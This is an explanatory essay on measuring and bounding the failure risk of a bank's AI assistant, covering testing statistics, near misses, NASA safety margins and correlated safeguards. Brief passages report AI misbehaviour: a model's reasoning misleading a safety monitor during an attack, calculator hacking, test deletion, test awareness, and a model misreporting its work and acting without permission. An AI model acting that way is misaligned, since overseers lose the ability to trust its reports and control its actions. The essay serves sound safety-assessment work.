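Growth in the number of users also shortens the safe period. Suppose past use justifies confidence in five times as much future use. If the number of users is constant, one clean year covers the next five. If it grows steadily from zero throughout, one clean year covers only the next √(5 + 1) − 1 years, or about 1.45, by Bishop and colleagues' formula.

### What a clean record is worth after a change

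All this arithmetic assumes that the system stays the same. Suppose the assistant has completed a million clean conversations when the vendor replaces the model. The bank could discard the record, keep it or give it less weight.

The case for discarding the record is that it describes a different system. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical use. Findings on language models partly support this strictness, because a new version can behave quite differently on one narrow task. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined whether models preserve the small tests that programmers write inside Python code. Claude Haiku 3 kept all of the tests, Haiku 3.5 deleted all of them, and Haiku 4.5 again kept all of them.

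If the system changes often, discarding the record after each change keeps the upper bound on serious failures high. A bank that started again every month would never have more than 10 million clean conversations, so its upper bound could never fall below about three serious failures a month. With weekly updates, it could never fall below about 13 a month.

The case for keeping the record is strongest when a change can only help. If the bank adds a second program that can block a reply but never write one, any disclosure that gets through would also have got through before. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, accept this reasoning but warn that even safety additions and bug fixes occasionally make a system less reliable. An assessor's confidence in an improvement should therefore depend on how often similar changes have made things worse.

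Salako and colleagues consider the standard too strict and favour discounting old evidence, since small changes rarely ruin a reliable system and the old evidence is still relevant, though less so. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates the discount for a driverless car moving from winter to summer driving. In its example, an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous can use 1,000 clean winter scenarios in place of about 120 clean summer ones. More winter driving eventually stops helping, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

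That discount applies to new conditions, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for later work. Until someone extends the method, the bank could reasonably discount its record after a minor change to the instructions and start a new record after switching to a new model. Some of the account-number program's own record would still count, although a new model may send it kinds of reply it has never checked.

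### Too many chances to pass

Frequent testing gives bad versions more opportunities to get lucky. Suppose the bank requires 2,995 clean conversations, a test that a version with a serious failure rate of 0.1% passes 5% of the time. If the team builds 20 versions that are all this bad and tests each on new conversations, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

The team would release the version that passed and would honestly report a clean record with 95% confidence.

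The bank can require any version that passes the first test to pass a second one on another 2,995 new conversations. A bad version passes both with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so the chance that any of the 20 does so is about 5%. This adds little extra testing because only versions that pass the first test need the second. The bank must also count every version it tried, including those it abandoned.

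### Reused and leaked tests

New conversations cost money, so teams reuse old ones. If the bank's engineers adjust the assistant until all 60 failed conversations pass, its score on the 3,000 becomes perfect. That score no longer estimates the failure rate, because the engineers may have fixed only those 60. Similarly, a regression set deliberately built from past failures can show that an old failure has returned, but not how often the assistant fails.

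Ordinary reuse of a test may do less damage than textbooks suggest. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 small models and chose their training settings using either separate data or the test itself. Using the test raised scores on all five benchmarks, but the increase was usually small compared with other sources of chance variation. The ranking of models hardly changed, provided that every model had the same advantage. A correct ranking helps the bank choose a version, but the bank also needs to know how often that version will fail.

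Reusing test questions is riskier when the feedback is detailed. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the feedback to build a final entry. When the benchmark revealed a total score only when it set a new record, the final entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. When the benchmark revealed the separate task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had matched on every task, this happened in 95% of trials. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this happens in normal development. A bank that scores fees, tone and privacy separately should be more careful about reuse than one that uses a single score.

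Tests can also leak into training. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes contamination, in which the training data contain the test questions, from overtraining on the kind of task being tested. If the bank sent its chat logs to the vendor for training and then tested the new model on them, the model might reproduce memorized answers.

The safest remedy is a fresh set of conversations that nobody has used for development. When such conversations are scarce, the method in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeatedly splits the available questions, using one part to choose a version and the other to score it.

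Another remedy is to reveal less about the test results. *The Ladder* (2015) describes a scoring system that reports a new result only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. If the best version had 60 failures and the margin were 15, engineers whose next version had 52 would see "60" again, so they couldn't chase small, lucky gains. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes Thresholdout, a method that adds random noise to its answers and stops answering once developers have used up a fixed budget.

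### A test the bank can check at any time

Checking the same test repeatedly causes a similar problem. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) notes that if each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, someone who checks a stable model every day will almost certainly get one within a year. Netflix's developers kept checking canary results early with tests designed to be used only once, so Lindon and colleagues turned to sequential methods, whose error rate holds no matter how often someone checks the results.

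One such method treats testing as a series of bets. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes the general form. Here the bank wants to show that serious failures occur in less than 0.1% of conversations.

1. It fixes the limit of 0.1% and an error chance of 5% before testing, and starts with an imaginary $1.
2. Before each conversation, it bets part of its money that the conversation will be clean. In this example it always bets half.
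3. If the conversation is clean, it wins 1/999 of its stake, which multiplies its money by about 1.0005. If the conversation contains a serious failure, it loses the stake, which halves its money.
4. If its money ever reaches $20, which is $1 divided by 0.05, it concludes that the rate is below 0.1%. Until then it can continue or give up whenever it likes.

Here is how a test with one failure might go.

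| Point in the test | Money |
|---|---|
| Start | $1.00 |
| After 2,000 clean conversations | $2.72 |
| After one serious failure | $1.36 |
| After 3,000 more clean conversations | $6.10 |
| After another 2,373 clean conversations | $20.01 |

With a payout of 1/999, the bet is fair if the failure rate is 0.1% and loses money on average if the rate is higher. Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 with such bets to 1 in 20. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) explains the inequality in these terms, and *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) uses it to limit the chance that an AI system releases a wrong result.

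This freedom requires the bank to run more tests. The run above took 7,374 conversations, compared with about 4,740 for a plan that allowed one failure from the start. With no failures, the run would have taken 5,987. Betting everything each time would cut that to 2,995, the same as the ordinary clean-record test, but one failure would then leave the bank with nothing left to bet.

Each new version has to start with a new dollar, because the earlier winnings are evidence about the old version. Testing 20 versions this way is still a problem, since each would have a 5% chance of a lucky win. The bank could start each version with 5 cents and keep the $20 target, which limits the chance of a wrongful release across all 20 to 5%.

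Sequential methods can also monitor for change after release, though the benefits are less certain. In simulations, Farran's monitor detected changes about as reliably as the best rivals, but took much longer when a change affected only some inputs. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real forecasting data through detectors of this kind, and they raised an alarm in all 135 runs. In that study, the system's automatic response to alarms caused the harm. The bank should decide how much harm from a false alarm is acceptable before it connects an alarm to anything that switches the assistant off.

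### Counting near misses

Monitoring depends on what the bank records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* recommends logging each decision with the software version, the inputs and the conditions, and separating missed dangers from false alarms. It shows that a log that only counts failures can make a system look safer than it is, even to an assessor who tries to use the log cautiously. If the account-number program blocks a reply, for example, staff have to work out whether the reply would have disclosed anything.

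Serious failures may be too rare to give useful warning. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) therefore proposes counting near misses and anomalies. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can find the anomalies. A rise in either count could reveal a new failure mode before it harms anyone.

For known hazards, designers can set a safety margin and record every time the system enters it, such as when a car brakes violently. The bank can similarly record each disclosure that the account-number program blocks. Suppose the program blocks 99 of every 100 disclosures, and it blocks 20 in the first 100,000 conversations. Probably no disclosure has got past it yet. If an update raises the count to 60 in the next 100,000, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the bank can act while the expected number of disclosures that get past the program in that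 period is still below one.

Other near misses do not appear in an ordinary log. In Dietterich's example, a pedestrian jumps out of a car's way, and the car records that it kept the required two metres. At the bank, a customer might notice that the assistant is about to block the wrong card and correct it in time, and the log would show a successful block. To find such cases, someone has to ask what would have happened if the person had not reacted, and Dietterich says AI still needs methods for doing this automatically.

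The proposal is sensible but largely untested. Bishop and colleagues regard the link between such early indicators and actual accidents as a major open problem. Dietterich also lists reasons safety is harder to manage for general-purpose AI, including the very wide range of possible harms and the lack of defined operating conditions. The bank's assistant has a narrower job, which should make its near misses easier to define.

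Jonathan How, an MIT engineer on the National Academies committee, wants companies to report near misses as openly as accidents (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). That requires people to keep recording them. A falling count could mean the assistant has improved or that busy clerks have stopped filling in the form. The bank can find out which by staging a few near misses each month and checking how many the clerks record.

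## Deciding on release when part of the risk cannot be measured

Suppose the bank's engineers finish testing and tell the managers that the assistant will disclose another customer's account in one of every million conversations. At full traffic, that would be ten disclosures a month. The engineers argue that the rate is this low because a separate program checks every account number before the assistant can display it. Their argument might have a gap, because the program would have nothing to check if the assistant read out another customer's balance without displaying an account number.

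### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the risk only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the harmful event and A means that the argument is sound, the full risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the managers see a 0.1% chance that the argument is flawed, and think that a flaw would mean disclosures in 1% of conversations. The risk is then

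0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The total is about 11 in a million, of which the possible flaw accounts for 10. If the engineers lowered their own figure to one in a billion, the total would still be about 10 in a million, so their time is better spent looking for flaws.

Eleven in a million is an average of 110 disclosures a month, but the bank will probably see about ten, with a 0.1% chance of seeing 100,000. The correction hardly matters for common failures. If a flawed argument meant that minor failures occurred in 10% of conversations instead of 2%, the same 0.1% chance of a flaw would raise the estimate only from 2% to 2.008%.

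Serious flaws are common enough to justify the 0.1%. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also examine a safety analysis for the RHIC, a particle collider in New York State, which put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion a year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when two other researchers noticed that the safety case wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate was even lower, but the experts who approved the collider had missed the flaw.

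Ord and colleagues recommend checking the theory, the model and the calculation separately. In 1954, the designers of an American nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. At the bank, a model error might be a set of test conversations that includes no strangers, and a calculation error might be a wrong cell in a spreadsheet.

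If the claimed risk is 40%, a flaw might just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher, but if the claimed risk is one in a million, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a million.

The method's weakness is that both added numbers, the chance that the argument is flawed and the disclosure rate if it is, are guesses. It still shows how much the managers have to believe. If the chance of a flaw is 0.1% and they want it to add less than one in a million to the risk, they must believe that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations would lead to a disclosure even if the argument were flawed.

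A second argument can reduce the total risk. Suppose the bank also limits the assistant's database access to the logged-in customer's records, and the argument for relying on this limit has a 1% chance of being flawed. If the two possible flaws are unrelated, there is a 0.001% chance that both arguments are flawed, and the total risk falls to about 1.1 in a million.

### NASA's allowance for unknown risks

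Space engineers usually estimate the risk of a mission by listing the ways it could end in disaster and adding up their probabilities. The total leaves out anything not on the list. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded paper by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, uses past programmes to estimate how much risk these totals leave out.

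Benjamin and colleagues' main case is the Space Shuttle, which had two fatal accidents. In 1986 hot gas escaped past a seal in one of Challenger's boosters, and in 2003 a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing. NASA later built a detailed risk model from everything it had learned, and Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used it to recalculate the risk at important points since the first flight. Benjamin and colleagues then removed what the two accidents had taught engineers and calculated the risk again. The difference between the two results is the risk that even a thorough analysis would have missed at the time. Just before Challenger's last flight, the programme's 25th, the true risk was about five times what such an analysis would have found, and before the 87th flight it was about three times.

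Estimates from the 1980s and 1990s of the chance of losing a space shuttle crew varied widely. In 1982, one consultancy put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later, another consultancy, which relied more on failure data, put it at about 1 in 35. NASA's own partial analyses gave 1 in 131 in 1995 and 1 in 234 in 1998. According to a news report reproduced by the space-history site collectSPACE, a later study found that the shuttle had become ten times safer since its first flight and that the risk had fallen to 1 in 90, which implies about 1 in 9 at the start.

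The shuttle manager John Shannon said of the early risk that "there was no way to know at the time". That was true of the exact figure, but the flight record gave no reason for confidence. By the clean-record calculation, 24 flights without a loss give an upper bound of 11.7% on the risk of loss per flight, slightly worse than 1 in 9. Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because engineers had not addressed its main causes, and that the big reductions came after the accidents.

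Other programmes showed gaps of a similar size. Among 19 launch systems introduced between 1957 and 1999, 28% of early launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. Nuclear reactors had three core-melt accidents in 15,080 reactor-years, about four times the rate predicted by a 1975 study. Benjamin and colleagues used this history to set rough guidelines for the size of the missing risk.

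| Conditions | Missing risk, as a multiple of the listed risk | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with a stable failure rate | 0 | Several mature launchers |
| A new system with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety as the priority | About 1 | Delta rocket |
| A new system with some of the pressures in the next row | About 2 | Atlas rocket |
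| New technology or closely linked parts, significant time pressure, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 | Space Shuttle |
| Extreme time pressure, with safety a much lower priority | Up to 9 | Early Soyuz and Molniya rockets |

If an agency will accept a total risk of 1 in 100 and assumes that the risk its analysis missed is 4 times the listed risk, the listed risks may add up to no more than 1 in 500. The remaining four fifths of the allowance is for the missed risk.

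Benjamin and colleagues took both the multiples and the conditions in the guidelines from the same small number of programmes. They describe the figures as indications of typical size, not as a rule for every system. Even NASA does not always give the public a number. When reporters repeatedly asked about the risk of the Artemis 2 flight around the Moon before launch, NASA official Lori Glaze replied, "I wouldn't actually put a number on it", according to Space.com's *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*.

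### Whether the margin carries over to machine learning

The conditions in the fourth row describe many AI companies quite well. The number 4 is harder to transfer, because it applies only when the listed risk comes from a full analysis that agrees with the record of similar systems in long use, and no language-model assistant has such a record yet. A launcher also stays much the same for years while engineers remove causes of failure one by one. In the programmes that Benjamin and colleagues examined, this typically halved the total risk in about 40 flights. A bank whose vendor replaces the model twice a year may never use one model long enough to see a similar reduction.

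Setting the allowance for unlisted failures as a multiple of the listed risk also rewards carelessness. If one team lists failures expected to cause 20 disclosures a month, and another team assessing the same system overlooks half of that risk, the second team gets half the allowance even though it needs a larger one, and a team that lists no failures gets none.

The bank also should not multiply the 0.1% upper bound from its clean record by five, because that bound already covers any unlisted serious failure that the graders would have recognised. The bound does not cover customers who behave differently from those in the logs, but the bank can't use a multiple taken from rockets to predict how large that difference will be.

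Errors in AI forecasts can also exceed the whole NASA range. The last row of the table allows for a total risk ten times the listed risk, while OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. That was OpenAI's largest error, but the bank's forecasts could be just as wrong.

NASA's method is more useful to the bank than NASA's numbers. After each release, the bank can calculate the ratio of actual to forecast serious failures, and use the ratios collected so far to set the margin for the next release. Until it has several ratios, any multiple it chooses is a guess. The bank can't rely on a mathematical proof of safety instead. The National Academies report concludes that existing verification methods can't be scaled up to give meaningful guarantees for the large models behind such assistants.

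### Safeguards that need no list of failures

Even if the bank can't estimate how often an unlisted failure will occur, it can limit the damage. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposal for evaluating complete AI systems that nobody has yet tested in practice, uses a formula that separates the two:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given the failure) × average severity of the harm

The bank may know nothing about the first factor for a failure nobody has imagined, but halving each of the other two still cuts the expected loss by three quarters.

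Limiting an assistant's access is the most direct way to limit the harm from risks that can't be measured. An assistant that can open only the logged-in customer's records can't disclose anyone else's, no matter what it misunderstands. Srivastava recommends enforcing every such limit with a mechanism that doesn't depend on the model's output. An instruction not to open other records wouldn't qualify, because the assistant might ignore it.

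Limiting exposure reduces how many people a failure can reach before someone stops it. Suppose an unlisted failure affects 1 conversation in 100 and staff take two days to notice. At full traffic, it affects about 6,700 conversations. If only 5% of customers have the assistant, as in an early stage of a gradual release, it affects about 330. Noticing the failure within two hours at full traffic would reduce the number slightly further, to about 280.

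A safe fallback is a simpler way of working that the bank can switch to when something looks wrong. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building systems around unreliable models, gives the example of a driverless train that loses its laser sensor and continues on cameras alone, but more slowly and farther from other objects. The bank's fallback is its clerks, so if it dismisses most of them at launch, it will be unable to switch the assistant off.

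A check on results can trigger the fallback without identifying the cause of the problem. In the same chapter, a separate controller brakes a train when a motion sensor shows it leaning dangerously in a curve, whatever made the train go too fast. A program at the bank could compare the card system's records with the conversation a minute after each theft report and alert a clerk if the card is still active. This would catch false confirmations, forgotten requests and failures with causes that nobody has thought of.

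The release decision also depends on whether a mistake can be reversed. A bank can unblock a card it wrongly blocked, and it can hold large payments for a day so that staff can cancel them, but nobody can reverse a disclosure. Releasing a model can also be irreversible. OpenAI was able to restore an earlier GPT-4o within days because it ran the model on its own computers. When it delayed a downloadable model in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back" (quoted in The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*). A developer therefore needs stronger evidence before publishing weights than before offering the same model as a service it can switch off.

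These safeguards require a list of harms but not a list of failures. Limiting access to records doesn't protect a customer who falls into debt after following bad advice. Srivastava also warns that a system can do harm while working exactly as intended.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose the bank has two checks on outgoing replies and each misses 1 disclosure in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1 in 10,000. Without evidence of independence, the bank can rely only on much wider limits, which Srivastava credits to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For two safeguards that fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂,

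max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

For the bank's two checks, the joint failure rate could be anything from zero to 1 in 100. At the upper limit, every disclosure that gets past one check also gets past the other, so the second check adds nothing. With more safeguards, the upper limit is the failure rate of the best one.

Even a weak correlation between the two checks' misses makes the calculated risk far too low. If the correlation is only 0.1, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, about 11 disclosures in 10,000 get past both checks, compared with about 1 in 10,000 if the checks were independent.

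Such connections are common. *Planning for Mistakes* notes that models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems through PyPI, its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors. Two arguments for safety can also share a flaw. If a single mistake would undermine both the bank's account-number check and its limit on database access, the second argument doesn't lower the risk from 11 in a million.

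The bank can narrow the range by testing the second check on cases that the first has missed. If the second check stops all of 29 disclosures that got past the first, it probably misses fewer than 10% of such cases, which puts the joint rate below 1 in 1,000. This limit is ten times the figure for independent checks, but it is based on test results. The bank can also choose safeguards that work in different ways, such as a limit on database access and a program that reads replies, which have less in common than two language models do.

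### How developers decide now

Developers quantify defined behaviours but mostly express the overall judgement in words. OpenAI forecast failure rates for GPT-5.4, and Anthropic measured how often awareness of a test affected Claude Mythos 5.2's choices. However, OpenAI describes its thresholds for dangerous abilities in words. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra places a model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

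GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the model might do so. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests, then gave the model first to a limited set of organisations and kept its strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI therefore slowed the release before it was sure of the danger and limited access once it was sure. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

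On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes the model as better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

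Comparing a model with its predecessor is practical because it doesn't require a figure for the total risk. A bank could refuse any update that makes more false confirmations than the current version. But this rule works only for failures that already have a test, and only if the predecessor was safe enough. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was a response to measured failures, so it provides little evidence of how a developer would treat a model that passed every test but left its testers uneasy, as the GPT-4o update did.

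On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing advanced training, ideally with a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In the meantime, it relies on layers of protection. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists isolated test environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protections against misuse after release. These layers add less protection if they tend to fail together.

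Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code explicitly calls for a safety margin when a developer judges whether a severe, large-scale risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for uncertainty about the sources of the risk, the assessment itself and how well the safeguards work. One listed consideration is the accuracy of similar past assessments, which is also the basis of NASA's margin. The code does not specify the size of the margin, and it lets developers express their risk estimates in words. In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the code and a similar law in California.

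### Objections to margins and delay

Critics can fairly call any particular margin arbitrary, since nothing in the bank's data favours a multiple of 4 over 3 or 6. But leaving out the margin also means choosing a number, because it treats the missing risk as zero or close to it. Benjamin and colleagues found that in new systems the missing risk was usually at least as large as the listed risk. Engineers already accept margins elsewhere. NASA, for example, routinely requires reserves for cost and weight, and the shuttle programme still cost 4.6 times its original estimate after adjusting for inflation.

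*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that rough, disputed probabilities are unavoidable when someone has to choose and doing nothing is one of the options. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on either. The bank can reduce the arbitrariness by fixing its margin before testing, so that nobody can shrink it after a disappointing result.

Ord and colleagues argue that taking tiny risks seriously wouldn't forbid everything, even though dropping a pencil might somehow cause a catastrophe. When nobody can suggest how an action would cause the catastrophe, they say, not acting is just as likely to cause it, so the two possibilities cancel out. This doesn't apply to the bank, because it can easily explain how an assistant with access to accounts might disclose one.

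Delay has costs too, and rough probabilities are often good enough to weigh them. Suppose searching for another two weeks would cost the bank $2 million in lost savings and would find a serious flaw 70% of the time if there were one. Releasing the assistant with the flaw would cost $50 million. The search is worthwhile if the probability of a flaw exceeds 2 / (0.7 × 50), or about 6%. The managers don't need to agree on whether the probability is 10% or 30%, because either would justify the search.

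Delay can also harm customers. If the bank's clerks accidentally disclose 30 accounts a month and the assistant would disclose ten, each month of waiting causes 20 extra disclosures. That argument depends on trusting the engineers' estimate of one in a million. If the true rate were 11 in a million, the assistant would disclose an average of 110 accounts a month and the clerks would be safer. The bank could also start by releasing the assistant to only 5% of customers. If the engineers' argument then turned out to be flawed, with disclosures in 1% of conversations, there would be about 170 disclosures on the first day instead of the 3,300 expected with a full release, and staff checking for them could switch the assistant off that evening.
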